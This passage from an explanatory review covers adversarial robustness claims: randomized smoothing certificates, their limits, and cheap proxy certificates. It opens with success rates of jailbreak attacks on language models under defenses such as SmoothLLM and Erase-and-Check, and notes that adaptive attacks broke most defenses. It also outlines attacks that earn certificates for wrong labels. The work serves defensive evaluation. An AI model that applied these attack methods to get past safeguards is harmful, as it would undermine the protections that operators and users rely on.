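| Defense | Vicuna, fixed | Vicuna, direct | GPT-3.5, fixed | GPT-3.5, direct | Instruction following |
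|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | 56% | – | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 34% | 40% | 19.8% |
| Rewording | 22% | 28% | 24% | 22% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 20% | 22% | 12% | 16% | 36.7% |
| Erase-and-Check | 6% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 19.3% |

Attacks run directly on the defended system did only slightly better than fixed ones, which might mean that the defenses are robust or that the attack was too weak to exploit its access. Lin and colleagues call the direct attacks adaptive, but they used a general-purpose attack without redesigning it for each defense. The models they tested are also years older than those now in wide use.

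The argument that gradient attacks cannot adapt to SmoothLLM is weak. Robey and colleagues prove that the defense has no usable gradient and conclude that GCG cannot attack it adaptively, but the image defenses in the sixth section also lacked usable gradients, and attackers got around this with smooth approximations. Robey and colleagues tried one such approximation, and it produced suffixes no stronger than the ordinary ones. However, this was a single attempt by the designers of the defense, using an attack whose suffixes are especially sensitive to edits.

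Attacks tuned to a particular defense have done far better against other protections for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses, adapting their search methods to each one and using large computing budgets. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The defenses included protective instructions and training on known attacks, so the study is only indirect evidence about voting over noisy copies. But it is good reason to treat the 22% for Disrupt-and-Rectify on Vicuna as a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

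## What can an honest robustness claim about a deployed model say?

A company that calls its model robust may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

An honest robustness claim can report that particular attacks failed in an experiment. If an attack fails on all 300 images in a random test sample, its success rate on similar images is below 1%, with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't apply to other attacks. Xie and colleagues' random resizing defense kept 96.9% accuracy on fixed adversarial examples, but accuracy fell to 0% once an attacker averaged gradients over the randomness.

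An honest claim can report the percentage of inputs on which an adaptive attacker with a stated budget succeeded. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy at that budget. A reader can judge how tight the limit is only if the claim includes the norm, the budget, the number of attack steps, the number of noise draws per step and the number of tries the attacker had. DiffPure's measured accuracy fell from 70.64% to 46.84% at the same budget because the attack improved.

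A proof can guarantee that the model's answer to one particular input won't change under any perturbation within radius R in a stated norm. This holds against every attacker who stays within that radius, regardless of their knowledge or computing power.

The claim "We certified x% of test inputs at radius R" summarises many such proofs. It gives a lower limit on accuracy under attack for inputs like those in the test set, but it doesn't determine whether a particular new photograph will get a certificate.

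Upper and lower limits on accuracy under attack are most useful together. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier at $\sigma = 0.25$ labelled 67% of test images correctly and certified 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5. Its accuracy under the best possible attack within that radius is therefore between 49% and 67%, and an adaptive attack could lower the upper limit.

The certified and attack-based limits on a model's accuracy must refer to the same set of perturbations. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense that adds noise inside a network whose output can change only at a limited rate. It reports a certified accuracy of 53.9% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, and separately the accuracy that remains after strong L-infinity attacks. These two figures do not bound the same quantity,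 because an L2 certificate of that size covers only a tiny part of an ordinary L-infinity budget.

Their main table also marks the best result at each radius across two noise levels. On CIFAR-10, the system with $\sigma = 0.25$ has the highest clean accuracy (85.4%), while the system with $\sigma = 0.5$ has the highest certified accuracy at radius 2.0 (12.5%) but a clean accuracy of 80.7%. This is common practice, but a company can deploy only one of the two systems at a time.

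### What to report with a certificate

A certified accuracy means little without the settings that produced it. This table lists what a reader needs, with the figures for Cohen and colleagues' classifier:

| What to report | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and radius | They define which changes the proof covers | L2, 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Noise level | Each level is a different classifier | $\sigma$ = 0.25 |
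| Noisy copies per image | They limit the largest possible radius | 100,000 |
| Failure probability | Sampling can produce a false certificate | 0.001 per image |
| Clean accuracy | Noise lowers it | 67% |
| Abstentions | The system may return no label | 12% of images with a vote over 100 copies |
| Running time | It decides whether anyone can certify inputs as they arrive | 110 seconds per image on one graphics card |

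Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should also report memory use and how well the work divides among machines. Randomized smoothing needs many runs of the network, but a company can spread them over any number of graphics cards, each with just enough memory to hold the model. Methods that track bounds through every layer typically need one pass but much more memory. Cullen and colleagues also want researchers to put the radius in context, because a ball of radius 2 around an image may contain many other clean images in one dataset and none in another. The radius alone therefore doesn't show how much protection it gives.

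Suppose a company writes, "Our image classifier is certifiably robust to adversarial attacks." If its system were the one in the table, a sound version would be:

> For 49% of 500 ImageNet test photographs, our smoothed classifier (Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25) returned the right label and we proved that no change with an L2 length below 0.5 alters that label (pixel values run from 0 to 1). Each proof used 100,000 noisy copies of the photograph, took 110 seconds on one graphics card, and has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. When the classifier votes over 100 noisy copies, it labels 65% of unaltered photographs correctly and returns no label for 12%. We have no guarantee for larger changes, including most rotations and colour shifts, or for photographs unlike those in ImageNet.

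The 49% could be about four points higher or lower on another sample of 500 photographs. A careful writer would add that an L2 length of 0.5, spread evenly over a photograph, changes each pixel value by a third of a brightness step.

### How a true certificate can mislead

The certificate covers the result of the vote over noisy copies of an image. It gives no information about the base classifier's answer to the image without noise, and only a weak guarantee about its answer to a single noisy copy. If $\sigma = 0.25$ and the certified radius is 0.5, the winning label has 97.7% of the votes. After a perturbation of length 0.4, its share could fall to $\Phi(2 - 0.4/0.25) \approx 66\%$. The vote still returns the same label, but a service that classifies only one noisy copy to save money could return another label 34% of the time.

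A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns the same label to every input with probability 0.75. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the formula certifies every input at a radius of 0.17, even though the classifier is useless.

Real classifiers also have certified mistakes. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report how many ImageNet images a smoothed classifier certifies at all and how many it both certifies and labels correctly. The last column follows from the other two:

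| L2 radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Share of certified answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 60.0% | 24% |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 10% |

Nobody attacked these images. A paper that reports the second column as its certified accuracy would overstate it by up to 19 points.

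A certificate on an incoming image still lets the receiver infer that, if the sender changed an untouched photograph by less than the certified radius, the system would have given the original the same answer. But the receiver doesn't know whether that answer was right or whether the sender stayed within the radius.

**An attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong answer.** A large radius is therefore not a reliable sign of a correct label under attack, despite the pattern in the table. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack that makes large changes people hardly notice. It penalises changes that are jagged, shift the average colour, or differ between the red, green and blue values, so the result resembles soft shadows. It also averages its objective over 400 noisy copies of the image, which pushes the image towards a point where the model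 gives the noisy copies the same wrong label.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images where the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the less restricted version of the attack always found an adversarial example. These are the average certified radii for natural images and for the altered, mislabelled ones:

| Dataset and noise level | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma$ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
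| CIFAR-10, $\sigma$ = 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma$ = 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, $\sigma$ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, $\sigma$ = 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, $\sigma$ = 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images had larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level. To save computation, they tried only ten of the wrong labels on ImageNet, which may explain the weaker result.

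Each of these certificates correctly states that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within the certified radius of the altered image. The original photograph lies outside that radius because the attacker made a larger change than the threat model allows. A system that treats a certificate as evidence that nobody has tampered with an image will therefore accept these altered images.

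Publishing the radius for each input can also help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates to rule out regions where no adversarial example can exist. The attack found the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only people with trusted access to a model should see its certificates. This precaution matters most against attackers who can only send queries, because anyone who has the model can compute the certificates.

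**Real attackers need not stay inside a norm ball.** *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defenses published by the US standards agency NIST, describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing gradients. Such edits can easily exceed the L2 radii that smoothing certifies, as can a small rotation.

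**The certified ball may contain images whose correct label differs from the original's.** In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. At that radius, an attacker can brighten black pixels to 0.4 and dim white ones to 0.6, which leaves little of the original digit. The classifier's certificates come from bounds on each layer instead of noise, but the problem affects any certificate.

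Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes that make one digit look like another to people. For each image, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, picked the closest match, and moved the original towards it within the budget. They also made some changes by hand. They counted a change as successful if about 70% of a group of people agreed on a new label. At a budget of 0.4, the program's changes succeeded on 37% of 100 images and the handmade changes on 88%.

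The network's answers stayed the same wherever it had a certificate, as the proof guarantees, even when people would no longer give the image its original label. As a result, it agreed with people on only 60% of the examples made by a program and 12% of those made by hand. The 87% figure still counts such answers as correct if they match the original label.

Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because researchers had achieved strong robustness only there. On ImageNet, they show a change with an L2 length of 19 that replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and the largest radii in the tables above are far smaller. Sparse certificates for digits come closer to the size of a change that alters the correct label. Changing 20 pixels was enough to turn a 3 into a 5, and the best sparse method for digits in an earlier section had a median certificate of 13 pixels.

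The smoothing theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The rounded sum of a pixel value and a noise value can carry traces of the pixel value in its last digits, and a base classifier that reacts to those digits behaves in a way the theorem rules out. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a case where the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies 0.8 away. They used the same effect to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10.

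"Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics" corrects the usual certification procedure for rounding errors. The corrected procedure runs at about the same speed as the usual one when the input values come from a fixed grid, as in an 8-bit image, and it gave almost the same certificates for the image classifiers tested. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for a company that certifies its own network, but it matters more to a customer who accepts a certificate for a network that someone else built and might have rigged.

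### How a deployed system can void its certificate

Engineers often add steps to a smoothed classifier after the research is finished, and some of these steps invalidate the proof. One example is discarding the noisy copies on which the network is unsure, as explained in the section on changes to every pixel. The arithmetic in Khilji and colleagues' example shows where the error occurs.

The classifier takes a single number, returns label 0 for negative values and label 1 for positive ones, and is more than 90% confident only below −1 or above 1. The noise level is $\sigma = 1$ and the input is −0.1:

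1. A noisy copy falls below −1 with probability $\Phi(-0.9) = 18.4\%$ and counts as a vote for label 0.
2. A noisy copy falls above 1 with probability $\Phi(-1.1) = 13.6\%$ and counts as a vote for label 1.
3. The system discards the other 68.0%.
4. Label 0 gets $18.4/(18.4 + 13.6) = 57.6\%$ of the remaining votes, and the ordinary formula gives a radius of $\Phi^{-1}(0.576) = 0.19$.

If an attacker moves the input by 0.11, to +0.01, the two shares become 15.6% and 16.1%, and label 1 wins. The label therefore changes within the claimed radius of 0.19.

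The theorem limits how fast the 18.4% can fall and how fast the 13.6% can rise as the input moves. It does not limit their ratio to the 32.0% of copies that the system keeps, because that total also changes with the input. The repair is to put the original shares into the formula:

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.184) - \Phi^{-1}(0.136)\right) = \frac{1}{2}(-0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1$$

This is exactly the distance to the point where the label changes. The system can still discard uncertain copies when it answers, because dividing both shares by the same total doesn't change which is larger. It only has to count the discarded copies when it certifies.

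Khilji and colleagues choose the candidate label from one batch of noisy copies and estimate its share of the votes from another. They calculate two upper bounds on the strongest rival's share and use the smaller. One comes from counting the rival's votes directly, and the other from subtracting the candidate's votes and the discarded copies from the total. The repair needs no extra runs of the network.

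They tested the consequences on the released code and CIFAR-10 network of AuditVotes, a published smoothing system that discards copies with a confidence of 90% or less. On average, it kept about half of the copies. At a radius of 0.5, these are the shares of test images that each calculation reports as certified with the right label:

| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set |
|---|---|---|
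| Ordinary formula on the kept copies | 60.1% | 44.1% |
| Repaired calculation | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| No copies discarded | 39.2% | 24.0% |

Discarding copies seemed to add 21 points on CIFAR-10, but a valid calculation showed a seven-point loss. When Khilji and colleagues tuned the confidence threshold on separate data, the best choice was to keep every copy.

They also searched for actual failures around 128 images, chosen without looking at the network's answers. For 12 of the images, they verified a change of label at between 86% and 99% of the claimed radius. This count does not measure how common false certificates are, because a search can miss some.

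If the company processes an image before adding the noise, the certificate covers changes to the processed image, so the company also needs a limit on how much the processing can magnify a change. For example, if a contrast filter can make the difference between two images up to four times as large, a certified radius of 0.5 after the filter guarantees a radius of only 0.125 before it. Processing after the noise, as in denoised smoothing, doesn't cause this problem.

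### What cheaper certificates give up

Certification takes so long that few companies could run it on every input. Two papers from 2026 propose shortcuts, but both replace the ordinary guarantee with something weaker.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* cuts the time to certify an ImageNet image from 123.5 seconds to 10.8. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, certifying an image with a small CIFAR-10 network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691. The method uses a linear approximation of the network to predict how noise would spread the scores, then fits a simple probability distribution to that prediction. It draws 100,000 samples from this distribution instead of from the network and puts the top class's share of them into the usual formula.

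The stated confidence level accounts for the random draws from the fitted distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The paper proves a bound on one part of this difference, the error from fitting the distribution. The bound contains an unknown constant, is proved only for scores that vary little, and doesn't include the error from treating the network as linear.

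The paper's results suggest the remaining error is large. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, the method certifies 75.2% of images at radius 1.0, which requires the right label to have at least 97.7% of the votes. For a network that also had no training on noisy images, ordinary sampling could prove a majority for the right label on only 8.4% of images. If both results describe the same network, the fitted distribution badly misestimates the vote on at least two thirds of the images. The fast figures are estimates from an approximate model, and a company should not present them as certificates.

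Zargarbashi and colleagues are open about what they give up. Their proxy certificate replaces most of the computation with a quick check whose average error rate they control:

1. They run ordinary certification on 200 to 500 unlabelled images that resemble the expected inputs.
2. They define a proxy that runs the network on one noisy copy and approves the image if the network's score for the label is above a threshold.
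3. They choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves images that the ordinary certificate rejects.

The permitted error rate is 5%, but the threshold has to be stricter because an attacker may alter the image. By the argument that gives the certified radius, a perturbation of length 0.14 at $\sigma = 0.5$ can raise an error rate from 2.7% to 5%, so the proxy may make errors on at most 2.7% of the calibration images. For a radius of 0.75, the limit would be 0.08%. A set of 500 images is too small to establish a rate that low, and the basic method certifies nothing at that radius.

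On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the number of network runs per image fell from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 determine the label. The share of approved images fell from 70% to 56%, and the measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. If the system uses the full certificate whenever the proxy refuses, it approves 72% of images with an average of 829 runs per image. The 72% exceeds the ordinary certificate's 70% because it includes some false approvals, which the method permits.

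The proxy is guaranteed to wrongly approve at most 5% of all inputs, averaged over many inputs and over the choice of calibration images. An approval is wrong if an attack has changed the input's label. Because the 5% is a share of all inputs, up to 9% of approvals could be wrong if the proxy approves 56% of inputs. The errors may also fall on one group. If stop signs made up 4% of a system's inputs, the proxy could wrongly approve an attack on every one of them and still meet the guarantee.

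A guarantee that holds only on average gives weak protection against an attacker who chooses the inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the unaltered images come from the same source as the calibration images, which fails if an attacker can pick the photographs on which the proxy makes mistakes. They suggest using the method to audit large datasets, monitor a system, or decide which inputs need the full certificate.

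### What standards and laws ask for

Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defense against adversarial examples that have survived stronger attacks: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. They note that smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs, and that all three reduce accuracy and require extra computation. They also warn that many defenses in the wider field have no provable guarantee, and suggest that organisations using models in high-stakes settings may need measures beyond adversarial testing. NIST's guidance is voluntary and does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, so a company can follow it without publishing any particular figure.

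The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness the provider has tested the system for. But neither article sets a norm, a radius or a minimum accuracy under attack, so a provider could try to meet them with any of the four claims at the start of this section.

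Researchers disagree about whether certificates help in this setting. Cullen and colleagues argue that they may amount to "security theater", because people who see the word "guarantee" may drop other protections. They even say that the only reliable information a certificate scheme currently gives a user is the absence of a certificate. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certification is worthwhile, because resistance to small norm-bounded changes is a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, and because proofs end the cycle in which each new attack breaks the previous defense.

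The two sides hardly differ on what a certificate proves. The record of broken noise defenses favours certification, since a better attack cannot overturn a correct proof. Cullen and colleagues worry about how people read the proofs, but they support this concern with an analogy to privacy guarantees, not with measurements of how users of certified models behave. A company can avoid most of the danger they describe by stating the norm, the radius and the chance of a wrong label.

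Comparing systems is harder because papers use different networks, noise levels and numbers of copies. Cullen and colleagues point to VNN-COMP, a competition that runs verification methods with shared code on prescribed hardware and compares their success rates and running times. The competition does not include randomized smoothing.
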